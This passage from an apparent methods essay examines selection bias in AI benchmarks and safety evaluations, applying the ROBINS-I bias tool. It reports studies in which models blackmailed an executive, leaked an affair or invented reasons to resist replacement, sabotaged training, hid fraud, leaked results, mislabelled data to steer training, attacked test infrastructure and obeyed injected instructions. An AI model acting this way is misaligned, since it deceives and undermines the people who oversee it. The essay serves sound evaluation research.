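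Readers cannot infer from the published rates how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. If one draft in 300 produced blackmail 96% of the time and the rest never did, the average over all the drafts would be 0.3%. If most drafts produced it fairly often, the average could be 50%, and the published rates are consistent with both. Even that average would not be a rate for ordinary use, because every draft was an attempt to provoke blackmail. The researchers did not claim to have such a rate, and said they knew of no cases in real deployments.

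It is also unclear whether the scenario's artificiality raised or lowered the rates. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. The runs were grouped by these statements, not assigned at random. The difference could mean that tests underestimate the danger, but whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

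### The dispute over contrived scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), published soon afterwards by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is a broader critique of this kind of work. It compares studies of AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Ape researchers recorded impressive moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan, without working out how often such combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace in effect kept the whole candidate pool by documenting every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, after which the field collapsed.

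Summerfield and colleagues accept that the blackmail scenario shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it reveals "relatively little about their propensity" to do so, because the same behaviour might not occur in a less contrived setting. They point out that the study's researchers acknowledged the pressure on the model and its lack of other options in their supplementary material. This criticism is correct and applies to every rate in the study.

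Two of their other criticisms fit this study less well. They complain that research on scheming often lacks control conditions, but this study had them, and they say that not every criticism applies to every paper. They also suggest that a model told to pursue a goal may simply be following instructions. That can't fully explain the results, because Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when it wasn't assigned a goal.

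The blogger nostalgebraist was harsher, calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious". The central complaint was that the study had no clear threat model, an account of how a model could receive similar messages in a real situation and how its response would then do harm. Nostalgebraist thought the scenario was so strange that nobody could say what real situation it corresponded to.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the work was meant as an existence proof. Anthropic trains its models not to behave this way even in unrealistic situations, so a single example shows that the training failed and is worth understanding. He agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic and called them an early step towards finding realistic ones. This is a good defence of the claim that the behaviour exists. It doesn't answer the criticism about how often the behaviour occurs, but Hubinger made no claim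 about that.

nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. The company was now switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a model from OpenAI, the timetable was less rushed and the staff behaved more professionally. In 30 runs over three versions, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail only once. But it often leaked the affair to other employees or invented technical reasons to stop the switch, and it accepted the change without resistance in only about half the runs. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results.

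The blackmail mostly disappeared, but a wider kind of self-protective misbehaviour remained. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because "any attempt to subvert the change" covers far more than blackmail. The new result is more convincing than its size suggests, because nostalgebraist reported that none of the intermediate drafts had produced consistently good behaviour either. The scenario was therefore not one bad case picked from many harmless ones.

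The result still depended heavily on wording. The instructions told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When nostalgebraist deleted that passage from one of the realistic versions, the self-protective behaviour appeared in none of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 28%, but even that would be a large drop from around half. Both nostalgebraist and Lynch reported that blackmail continued in the original scenario without the passage.

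### Anthropic's 2026 follow-up

A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four new kinds of failure in newer models. They searched for failures in simulated deployments, then ran each of three agent scenarios 20 times per model. Their report was more open about selection than the 2025 study. They named the models used to develop each scenario, gave uncertainty ranges, published the transcripts and warned that comparisons between models were "biased by adverse selection".

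| Behaviour counted | Models mainly used to revise the scenario | Bad runs for those models | Most bad runs for any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a training run | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 and 11 of 20 | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20 |
| Altering company records to hide fraud | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 2 of 20 for Opus 4.5; no result for GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 |
| Leaking confidential safety results | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 and 1 of 20 | Five models, 1 of 20 each |

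Knowing which models researchers used to develop a scenario makes its results much easier to interpret. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the obvious outlier, but it is also one of the models the researchers were trying to provoke. Its rate may be high partly because they found details that made it misbehave. Claude Opus 4.5 went through the same process and never secretly sabotaged the run, so the process alone doesn't explain Gemini's result.

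The fraud scenario is more informative for comparing models. Revising it on Claude Opus 4.5 should, if anything, have made that model alter records more often, but Claude did so in only two runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. Selection against DeepSeek can't explain this gap, though a scenario revised on DeepSeek might still have given a different one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may also have inherited weaknesses from GPT-5.2.

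Gemini engaged in secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%. A model with no cases in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models.

The leaking scenario shows how revising a scenario can remove the original finding. The main transcript came from Claude Opus 4.5, which secretly helped a fictional employee reveal safety results. In the later count of direct leaks, Opus 4.5 had none in 20 runs, but this was not a failed replication of the transcript. The count was zero partly because the researchers had changed the scenario, and earlier versions with a more active human go-between had produced more leaks from that model. The count also excluded cases where the model only coached a human, because the researchers couldn't reliably score them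 automatically.

The fourth experiment is the best protected against selection. Models had to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts when the prompt said that non-compliant transcripts would serve as negative examples in training, compared with 3.3% when the prompt said that compliant transcripts would.

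Both conditions used the same transcripts, and neither was the run used to select them, so regression to the mean can't have produced this difference. The comparison with other developers' models is weaker. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11.1% of the time in the first condition, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. They therefore don't treat the low rates for other developers' models as proof of generally good judgement.

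Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was 0%, rising to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. The improvement is real, and the earlier rates were too high for regression to the mean to explain it. But the scenario is now public and was built around the weaknesses of older models. A fall from 96% to zero is therefore weak evidence of how many other failures a new search would find, and the 2026 search found several.

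### OpenAI's hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI publishes two kinds of measurement that show how much a selected set can differ from ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, includes tests built around cases in which OpenAI's existing models had not yet given ideal responses. On the harassment cases, 82.2% of GPT-5.5's responses were acceptable.

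For the second measurement, OpenAI took a broadly representative sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.5 write a new version of the last response in each. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns would break the harassment policy.

The 17.8% figure is about 300 times the 0.056% figure, and both can be right because they have different denominators. The first is a share of responses to difficult cases about harassment, while the second is a share of all turns, most of which have nothing to do with harassment. If every violation in ordinary use came from cases as hard as those in the test, such cases would need to make up only about 0.3% of turns.

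OpenAI states that the error rates on the hard cases don't represent average traffic. Readers can still underestimate the risk to someone who is discussing harassment if they take it to be 0.056%. The hard cases may be a better guide to that risk, though they overstate it because OpenAI chose them for being troublesome.

The hard cases are also an uncertain measure of progress. On harassment, GPT-5.1 scored 70.6%, GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2%. If the older models' own failures helped to shape the cases, that may have lowered their scores relative to GPT-5.5's. Any such advantage for GPT-5.5 can't be large in every category, though, since its score on extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%. Its score on hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, which OpenAI investigated and traced to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. Checking only the scores that look bad will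 tend to find errors that make the model look worse than it is, and will miss those that make it look better.

### Why the ordinary-traffic estimates also need care

An unfiltered sample solves the selection problem, but it doesn't make estimates from different reports comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which introduced the method in March, put harassment violations at about 0.047% of outputs. The April figure for GPT-5.5 was 0.056%. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns (0.0086%) for the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

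The apparent sixfold improvement in three months is probably not real. OpenAI had changed its procedure substantially and warned that the earlier report's estimates were not comparable with the new ones. When it applied the new procedure to both models, it predicted about the same overall amount of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5.

In the March report, OpenAI also tried to convert a result on selected cases into a rate for ordinary use. A fairness test used more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considered these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divided the measured bias by ten. This is better than reporting the raw figure, but it assumes that the prompts are ten times harder for every model. They might be no harder than ordinary traffic for a new model that doesn't share GPT-4o-mini's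 weaknesses, and dividing by ten would then understate that model's bias by a factor of ten.

### Provocation tests in a newer report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives similar warnings about its hard cases and adds one about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI calls "expected" given how it made the test. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This guards against overfitting to one attacker, but the test still puts the older models at a disadvantage.

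Another test exposed a model to a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. OpenAI had "repeatedly revised" the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. If OpenAI based its revisions on Sol's behaviour, some of this gap comes from those revisions.

In a third test, OpenAI picked the hardest tasks from a set of hacking problems and planted a shortcut that a model could reach only by attacking the test's infrastructure. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Here OpenAI selected tasks by difficulty, which affects both models, and it had written the test after a real incident involving similar problems.

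The improvement was smaller in simulated everyday work. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The tests measure different things, so their results don't have to agree. But a reader who saw only the two provocation tests might conclude that Astra had stopped misbehaving, even though it still received serious flags on ordinary tasks. OpenAI cautions that zero attacks in the hacking test don't establish that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

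### Conversations that users had flagged as wrong

OpenAI's test of factual accuracy uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. Selecting conversations by these reports is a failure filter, and it gives a newer model two possible advantages.

Suppose an older model answers 900 easy questions, with a 5% chance of error on each, and 100 hard ones, with a 60% chance. It makes about 105 errors, and users flag them all. If the same model answers those 105 questions again, it will get only about 38 wrong, even though it has not improved. A new model that is equally accurate overall but has unrelated weaknesses will get about 11 wrong.

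As with a filtered benchmark, rerunning the older model would remove the part of the difference between the models that is due to regression to the mean. The older model would still be at a disadvantage, because the scenarios were selected for its misbehavior.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than the older model's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. It attributed the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The 3% figure suggests that OpenAI reran the older model instead of using its original, flagged answers. All of those answers supposedly contained an error, so comparing against them would almost certainly have shown a much bigger drop. Even so, a 3% improvement on questions selected this way is weak evidence that GPT-5.5's responses were less likely to contain an error in general.

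The GPT-5.6 report also measured whether the new model repeated the specific error that the user had flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Selection would produce this pattern, because a model that makes different mistakes will repeat fewer old ones even if it makes as many in total. The overall error rate is therefore the better measure of accuracy, though the repeat rate still helps a developer check whether a particular complaint has gone away.

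OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol, as well as fewer repeated ones, which is a more convincing result. It also made clear that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so any model that became better at avoiding obvious mistakes but worse at avoiding subtle ones could still appear to improve on this test.

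## Judging the risk of bias with the ROBINS-I selection questions

A reviewer who uses ROBINS-I rates one numerical result at a time, such as o3-mini's 5.6-point lead over o1 on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, rather than the exam as a whole. Other results from the same exam may deserve a different rating. A comparison between Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 carries less risk of bias because neither model was used to filter the questions.

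The reviewer then describes the target trial, or ideal experiment, by specifying the eligible items, the model or method that counts as the intervention, and the comparator. Sterne and colleagues tell reviewers to take the eligibility rules from the study itself. When items have been filtered, this step can matter more than any later answer, because "the 400 questions that the first model failed" and "all 1,000 questions" define different trials.

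Sterne and colleagues wrote ROBINS-I for studies that compare treatments, so applying it to benchmark items and models requires interpreting its wording. A similar tool for model evaluations would be useful, since Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception, sycophancy and similar behaviour in models need stronger evidence before they can support decisions about deployment or regulation.

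### The questions about selection

ROBINS-I groups possible biases into domains. Cochrane's guidance on the earlier version lists selection of participants as the second of seven domains. In the November 2025 text, this domain is the third of six, and the old questions 2.2 and 2.3 have become 3.4 and 3.5.

The domain's first two questions, 3.1 and 3.2, cover whether the study counted everything that happened after treatment began. They rarely matter for a benchmark, where a model receives an item and the grader scores the answer. They could matter for a long agent task if the researchers started counting failures only after the first hour.

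The other six questions deal with selection more directly. The table restates them for items and models.

| Question | Restated for items and models | When to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Did the choice of items depend on something observed after a compared model had started on them? | Always |
| 3.4 | Was that observation likely to be associated with which model was running? | After yes to 3.3 |
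| 3.5 | Was it likely to be influenced by success or failure, or by a cause of success or failure? | After yes to 3.4 |
| 3.6 | Is it likely that the analysis corrected for all of the selection? | After yes to 3.5 |
| 3.7 | Did sensitivity analyses show that the selection made very little difference? | After no, or no information, to 3.6 |
| 3.8 | Was the selection severe enough to keep the result out of a pooled estimate? | After no, or no information, to 3.7 |

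Reviewers can also answer "probably yes" or "probably no", which have the same effect as "yes" and "no".

The answer to question 3.3 is "no" if a team selects items by topic or length, because it could have applied the rule before running any model, but normally "yes" if it keeps the items a compared model failed. Items lost to missing data belong in a separate domain. The 649-question subset in *FUSE* excludes questions with no correct response, which is selection by outcome, and questions with too few completed responses, which is missing data.

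Question 3.4 separates rules that look at one side of a comparison from rules that treat both sides alike. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety study from the UK AI Security Institute in which the researchers tried to treat both sides alike. They built 11 simulated settings and measured how 12 features, such as a threat to replace the model, changed the behaviour of 23 models. Their first versions typically produced no misbehaviour, so they revised the settings until some appeared. They tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of features, including some without the threat. A reviewer could reasonably answer "probably no" to 3.4 for the effect of the threat, because the researchers sought revisions that raised average misbehaviour across combinations with and without it.

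For a failure filter, the answer to question 3.5 is "yes" because the rule uses the outcome itself. The phrase "a cause of the outcome" also covers indirect rules. For example, a team that dropped the items on which one model reasoned for unusually long would probably be dropping hard items, even if it never looked at the answers.

A correction might weight each kept item by the inverse of its chance of being kept, so that the kinds of item the filter mostly removed count for more. Sterne and colleagues accept such methods when their assumptions are likely to hold, but warn that no correction is possible when some of the data are completely unavailable. A team that discarded its rejected items and has no other information about them will usually get a "no" on question 3.6.

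Sensitivity analyses need results from outside the filtered set. In his study of the Ukrainian judges' examination, Ovcharov scored models on both the dropped and the kept items. Those scores suggest that the filter substantially widened GPT-5.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5, so the answer to question 3.7 for the lead on the kept items would be "no". *AGORA*'s check of 102 discarded tasks could support a "yes" for the two outside models tested on them, but the reviewer would also need to know how many tasks the filter removed.

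### From the answers to a rating

The algorithm uses the answers to suggest one of four ratings:

- Low means little or no concern about this kind of bias.
- Moderate means some concern, without a clear sign that the risk is important.
- Serious means that the study has important problems.
- Critical means that the problems are bad enough that the result should generally stay out of a pooled estimate.

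If the timing questions raise no problem, a "no" to 3.3, 3.4 or 3.5 points to Low, because selection causes this bias only when it is related to both the intervention and the outcome. If all three answers are "yes", reviewers move on to the questions about correction and sensitivity analysis. If they answer "yes" to either of those, they stop there. Otherwise, reviewers use 3.8 to choose between Serious and Critical. Sterne and colleagues tell them to answer "no" or "no information" to 3.8, which gives Serious, unless there is clear evidence that the selection bias was severe.

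Reviewers can override the algorithm's rating if they give a reason, and they can add the likely direction of the bias. The rating concerns material bias, meaning bias large enough to make an important difference to the size of the estimated effect. A result's overall rating defaults to the worst it receives in any domain, so a result rated Low for selection can still get a worse overall rating because of faulty answer keys, which are assessed under measurement of the outcome.

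The order of the questions is a weakness when a paper doesn't explain how it chose its items. Question 3.4 applies only after a "yes" or "probably yes" to 3.3, so a reviewer who answers "no information" to 3.3 skips the remaining questions about the filter. "Probably yes" is a better answer if the benchmark's makers describe it as adversarial, or if one well-known model scores suspiciously close to zero on it.

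### Four ways to filter a comparison

Suppose a team wants to compare models A and B. Both are 54% accurate on the pool of 1,000 easy, middling and hard items from the earlier calculations, and their weaknesses are unrelated. The team keeps every item that a filtering model failed once. The filtering model is also 54% accurate, and when it is a relative of A, its chances of success correlate with A's at 0.5.

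| Filtering model | A's reported score | B's reported score | B's reported lead | B's lead in an ideal trial on the kept items | B's lead on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model unrelated to both | 54% | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A relative of A | 42% | 54% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| A, which the team then ran afresh | 30% | 54% | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| A, with the filtering run as its reported score | 0% | 54% | 54 | 24 | 0 |

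When an unrelated model does the filtering, its result on an item is like a difficulty rating assigned beforehand. The result would be the same whichever of the two compared models then received the item, so the answer to 3.3 is "no" and the risk of bias is Low. A real outside model would usually share some weaknesses with both A and B, so filtering with it would lower both scores.

When the filtering run is also the reported baseline, the bias is the one Sterne and colleagues describe. The rule guarantees A a score of zero, while B's successes and failures both count. The team selected the items after A had run, used only A's results, and based the choice on the outcome, so the answers to questions 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 are all "yes". Inclusion depended on both the intervention and the outcome, as it did in the folic acid studies that looked only at live births. An ideal trial on the kept items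 would give B a lead of 24 points, so the other 30 points of its lead are error.

The remaining two cases are harder to classify because the reported lead matches what an ideal trial on the kept items would find but is far from the true lead on the full pool. A medical trial would have the same problem if it recruited patients for whom drug A had already failed and randomly gave them either drug A again or drug B. Drug B would probably do better, and the result would be right for those patients, but it would mislead a doctor choosing a first treatment. The problem would be milder if the trial recruited patients for whom a close chemical relative of A had failed.

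One reading is that these cases involve effect modification, where an intervention's effect differs between subgroups. Sterne and colleagues say that ROBINS-I does not address effect modification. They also treat a mismatch between a study's target trial and the wider question as heterogeneity or generalisability rather than bias. In one of their examples, a study of blood pressure drugs began with 1.6 million people and analysed 15,540, under 1%, after restricting the group to patients with a particular treatment history. They present this restriction as part of specifying who was eligible. On this reading, A's first run is part of each item's history, so the answer to 3.3 is "no" and the rating is Low.

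On the other reading, the comparison began when A first tried the items. The team then selected items by A's results, which partly reflect the items' lasting difficulty, and that difficulty also affects A's later score. The answers to 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 are all "yes", and the rating is Serious unless the team corrected for the selection or showed that it hardly mattered. Question 3.1 gives this reading some support, because under it, a study is open to bias if it includes patients who were already taking a drug and misses those who had an early bad outcome. The argument is weaker when a relative of A did the filtering, since the relative isn't part of the comparison.

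The first reading fits the text better. Sterne and colleagues define bias by comparison with a target trial whose eligibility rules come from the study, and a fresh run on the kept items gives the same result as that trial would. But a reader could easily take a Low rating to mean that the leaderboard is fair. An adapted checklist therefore needs an added question, such as "Did the rule for keeping items use results from one of the compared models or a close relative, and does the claim go beyond the kept items?"

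If the answer is "yes", the reviewer should say which model the filter handicaps and warn that the difference may not hold for the candidate pool. Recording this answer separately is better than including it in the rating. Otherwise, a "Serious" rating could mean either that the number is wrong or that it is right for an unusual set of items, and these problems need different remedies.

### Problems that belong under other headings

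A claim that only reports a rate, such as Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate, has no comparator, so question 3.4 would have no answer. It should be judged like a survey, by asking what population the rate is supposed to describe, how the researchers sampled it, and what they left out.

Dropping scenarios after the main results are known comes under a different domain, selection of the reported result. The researcher in the winner's curse calculation did this when she tested a shutdown threat in ten variants of a scenario and reported the one with the largest effect. Her choice falls under question 6.4, on whether someone probably picked the reported number from several subgroups because of the results. If she had chosen the variant in a pilot run that included only the threat condition, and run the comparison afterwards, the problem would belong in domain 3.

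A useful test is whether results for both conditions already existed when the researcher dropped the material. If they did, a reviewer can ask for the missing comparison. If the pilot covered only one condition, someone would have to run the other on the dropped material before the two could be compared.

Published descriptions don't always show what kind of selection took place. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. It reports that the original study used eight questions "selected post-hoc" because they showed interesting behaviour. If the researchers had already compared models trained on insecure and secure code when they chose the questions, this was selection of the reported result. If they had seen only the insecure-code model's answers, it was closer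 to a pilot run. A reviewer who can't tell which happened should note both possibilities.

The strongest protection against bias in domain 6 is a detailed analysis plan that the researchers settled before seeing the outcomes (question 6.1). Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, preregistered their study. Such a plan does little to reduce bias in domain 3, because researchers can preregister an analysis of scenarios they have already filtered.

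### Why the tool for randomised trials has no selection domain

Unlike ROBINS-I, *RoB 2*, the standard tool for randomised trials, has no domain for the selection of participants. It might otherwise seem a better choice, because AI researchers decide which model receives which item. Like ROBINS-I, it uses signalling questions and applies to one specific result. It has five domains. Its ratings are "Low", "Some concerns" and "High", as Higgins, Savović and colleagues explain in *Chapter 8* of the Cochrane Handbook.

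This is because a trial normally enrols its patients before randomly assigning their treatments, so enrolment can't depend on what the assigned treatment did to them. RoB 2 does cover the loss of patients after assignment, as a missing-data problem.

Some trials select patients by their response to a treatment during a run-in period before random assignment. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug for a month and 400 improve. The trial enrols only those 400 and randomly assigns them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for the 400, but the selection limits who the result applies to, because the drug will probably look better than it would have in all 1,000.

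A failure filter works like a run-in that keeps the patients who did *not* improve, and a fresh run is like the randomised stage that follows. The serious mistake would be to count the run-in month as part of the trial, because the trialists in the drug example would then report that 100% of patients on the drug had improved. Trialists have little reason to do this, because their design includes a separate stage for measuring the effect. Benchmark teams sometimes have only the filtering run, so the ROBINS-I selection questions are useful to them even though they control the experiment.

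### Rating three results

The table rates three results from the earlier sections, first as claims about the kept items or scenario, then as wider claims.

| | Gain from Schröder's first training round | o3-mini's lead over o1 on Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate under pressure, minus its rate in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported difference | 11.7 points | 5.6 points | 96 points |
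| Rating for the kept items or scenario | Serious | Low | Low |
| Rating for the wider claim | Critical | Serious | Serious |
| Likely direction of bias | Favours training | Favours o3-mini | Away from no effect |

Schröder's first-round gain is at Serious risk of bias, even for the 889 kept programs. Schröder ran the original model afresh on the filtered exam, which resembles the case in which A filtered the items and then took them again. But the fresh run did not reduce the bias, because the instability came from training, which the original model had not gone through. Its score is therefore like that of a filtering run reported as the baseline.

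There is also direct evidence that the bias is severe for the wider claim, that training made the model better at predicting the output of programs like these. The gain on the fresh, unfiltered exam was only 0.4 points. Keeping only the programs in that exam that the original model had missed would give a gain of 3.8 points for the same models, about nine times as large. This supports answering "yes" to question 3.8 and a rating of Critical. A cautious reviewer could stop at Serious, because selection doesn't explain the whole gap between the two exams. The choice makes little difference in practice, since the fresh exam gives a better estimate of the gain.

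On Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues ran o1 again after it had helped to filter the questions. o3-mini's lead is therefore a fair result for the questions in the exam, and the risk of bias is Low if those are the eligible items. The answer to the added question becomes "yes" if someone cites the lead as evidence that o3-mini is better at expert questions in general.

A reviewer who makes the whole candidate pool eligible will answer "yes" to 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5. Without both models' scores on the rejected questions, the reviewer has no good basis for correcting the bias or running a sensitivity analysis, and no clear evidence that the bias is severe, so the rating is Serious. The bias probably favours o3-mini, but by less than o1's full handicap, because o1-mini also helped to filter the text-only questions and o3-mini may share some of its weaknesses.

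The blackmail result compares a scenario that contains both a threat and a goal conflict with a control that contains neither. This kind of contrast can go wrong through what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis, in which a team revises a threatening scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Regression to the mean would produce some decline even if the threat had no effect. They cite the blackmail study as one that openly listed such revisions.

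Regression to the mean can't explain a difference as large as 96 points. The scenario was carefully tuned, but not so fragile that almost any change would reduce blackmail, since blackmail continued when Lynch and nostalgebraist deleted the passage about the model's goals. A rating of Low risk of bias is reasonable for this scenario.

The same difference is at Serious risk of bias as an estimate of how much threats and goal conflicts matter in workplace scenarios generally. The revisions were meant to produce blackmail under pressure, so the answers to 3.3, 3.4 and 3.5 are "yes", and the researchers had no unselected set of scenarios with which to correct the estimate. Järviniemi and colleagues' later results support the direction of the effect but not its size. Where they found a clear effect, goal instructions and goal conflicts changed behaviour in the expected direction 92% of the time,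 while the effects of threats were less consistent. Their settings also covered milder misbehaviour, such as hiding a message from the chief executive. Given this evidence, a Critical rating would be too harsh, but the evidence doesn't show that selection had a minimal effect on the 96-point difference.

### How consistently reviewers use ROBINS-I

Reviewers often give the same medical study different risk-of-bias ratings. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, found 171 studies that had ROBINS-I ratings from more than one systematic review. The ratings agreed 58.6% of the time for the selection domain and 63.0% of the time for the overall rating.

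Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.285 for selection and 0.404 overall. Saadi and colleagues point out that each published rating probably already reflected a consensus between two reviewers, so people working alone would likely agree even less.

An earlier test gave a worse overall result. *Methodologically rigorous risk of bias tools for nonrandomized studies had low reliability* (Jeyaraman, Rabbani and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in which two pairs of reviewers applied ROBINS-I to 44 studies. Agreement on the overall rating was poor, both between individuals and between pairs, and an assessment took about 48 minutes. According to Saadi and colleagues, selection was one of the domains on which the pairs agreed most, so it isn't clear that selection is harder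 to judge than other kinds of bias.

Many reviewers also skip the preparatory steps. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues, 2025) examined 492 reviews from the second half of 2022. Only one met all ten criteria for applying and reporting the tool, and five specified a target trial. Among the reviews that reported ROBINS-I results, 12% linked them to particular outcomes and 3% gave answers to the signalling questions. An appraisal of a filtered benchmark would be hard to use without these details, because the rating for o3-mini's lead changes from Low to Serious depending on which items are eligible.

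Reviewers in medicine have also had trouble with the questions about links to the intervention and the outcome. Those in *Applying the ROBINS-I tool to natural experiments*, a public health paper, asked for clearer guidance on how to tell the two apart. Switching tools may not help much. *Scoping review of software implementations of risk-of-bias tools and quantitative bias analysis* found 24 tools with questions about selection bias, only three of which gave structured guidance for turning the answers into a judgement.

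All of these agreement figures come from the 2016 version. Cochrane expects the second version to make ratings more reliable, partly because its new algorithms suggest a rating from the reviewers' answers. Reviewers can still answer the questions differently, though. Training might help, since Saadi and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which agreement improved after reviewers received guidance on the tool. For AI tests, the guidance would need to specify which items are eligible and how close two models must be to count as relatives, preferably before rating starts.

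## Filtering without the bias, and correcting a filtered result

A team can avoid most of the errors described so far, and the precautions take much less work than writing the questions. Correcting the results afterwards can recover some of what a careless filter lost, but it requires information that the team may not have kept.

### Building a filtered test

A team would take the following steps in order. The figures come from the pool of 1,000 easy, middling and hard items, on which the reference model is 54% accurate.

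1. State the claim and the population it concerns. This costs only time, and it stops a team from finding out too late that its items can't answer its question. "Model B is better on questions that current models find hard" calls for a filtered set, but "model B is better at accounting" does not. The mix of items matters even without a failure filter. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes drawing 1,000-item tests from one large collection in four ways, which gave different mixes of subjects. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points between the four in English and by 5 points in Korean.
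2. Filter with models outside the comparison. This prevents a false lead of up to 24 points, which would remain even after a fresh run. The price is that the team can't fairly rank the filtering models, which may be the ones readers most want to see. If every leading model has to be in the ranking, a panel from several developers at least spreads the handicap around.
3. Run each item several times before deciding. Four runs per item cost 4,000 answers instead of 1,000. A rule that keeps items with at most one success in four would retain about 284 of the 300 hard items and only one or two of the 400 easy ones. A single run retains 270 hard items and 40 easy ones.
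4. Discard the filtering runs and score every model afresh. If a filtering model is also in the comparison, this costs one extra answer per kept item, and after a one-failure filter it removes an error of 30 points.
5. Keep a random sample of the whole pool beside the hard set. Schröder's fresh exam and OpenAI's sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic did this job. A sample of 200 items measures an accuracy of 54% to within about 7 points either way. It says much less about rare misbehaviour, because a model with no bad runs in 200 scenarios could still have a true rate of about 1.5%.
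6. Check answer keys on dropped items as well as kept ones. A team that audits only the kept items will miss wrong keys that happened to match the filtering model's own mistakes, and it won't learn whether the filter concentrated the errors. Auditing 100 items from each group at ten minutes each takes an expert about 33 hours.
7. Publish the pool size, the rule and the dropped items, along with the filtering results. This lets other people correct the scores for a different purpose. The main cost is that developers may train on anything public, so a team might share the dropped items only on request.

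### A screening study as a worked example

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, followed several of these steps in a study of what customers gain and lose when OpenAI replaces one model with the next. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A question that all three models always answer correctly can't show a change, so they needed benchmarks on which the models' scores could still rise or fall.

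They fixed their screening rule before the main study. They took 11 candidate benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, drew 30 random items from each, and ran every item ten times on each of the three models. An item counted as informative if at least one model solved it in 10% to 90% of its runs. In each category, they chose the benchmark with the largest share of informative items, if that share was at least 35%. They selected SuperGPQA, with 13 informative items out of 30, Omni-MATH hard, with 21, and IFBench, with 17. GPQA Diamond had 8 and MMLU-Pro had 2.

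They left the screening answers out of the analysis. For the main study they drew 500 items at random from SuperGPQA and 100 from Omni-MATH hard, took all 300 prompts in IFBench, and ran each item 50 times per model. That produced 135,000 answers. The screening produced at most 9,900, so leaving those out increased the number of answers they had to collect by at most about 7%.

The repeated runs were necessary. Across the three pairs of models and three benchmarks, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes, meaning that a model's success rate on an item moved by at least 20 points and by more than chance would explain. When they picked one answer at random from each model instead, those answers showed the right change in 207 cases, the opposite change in 18, and no change in 232.

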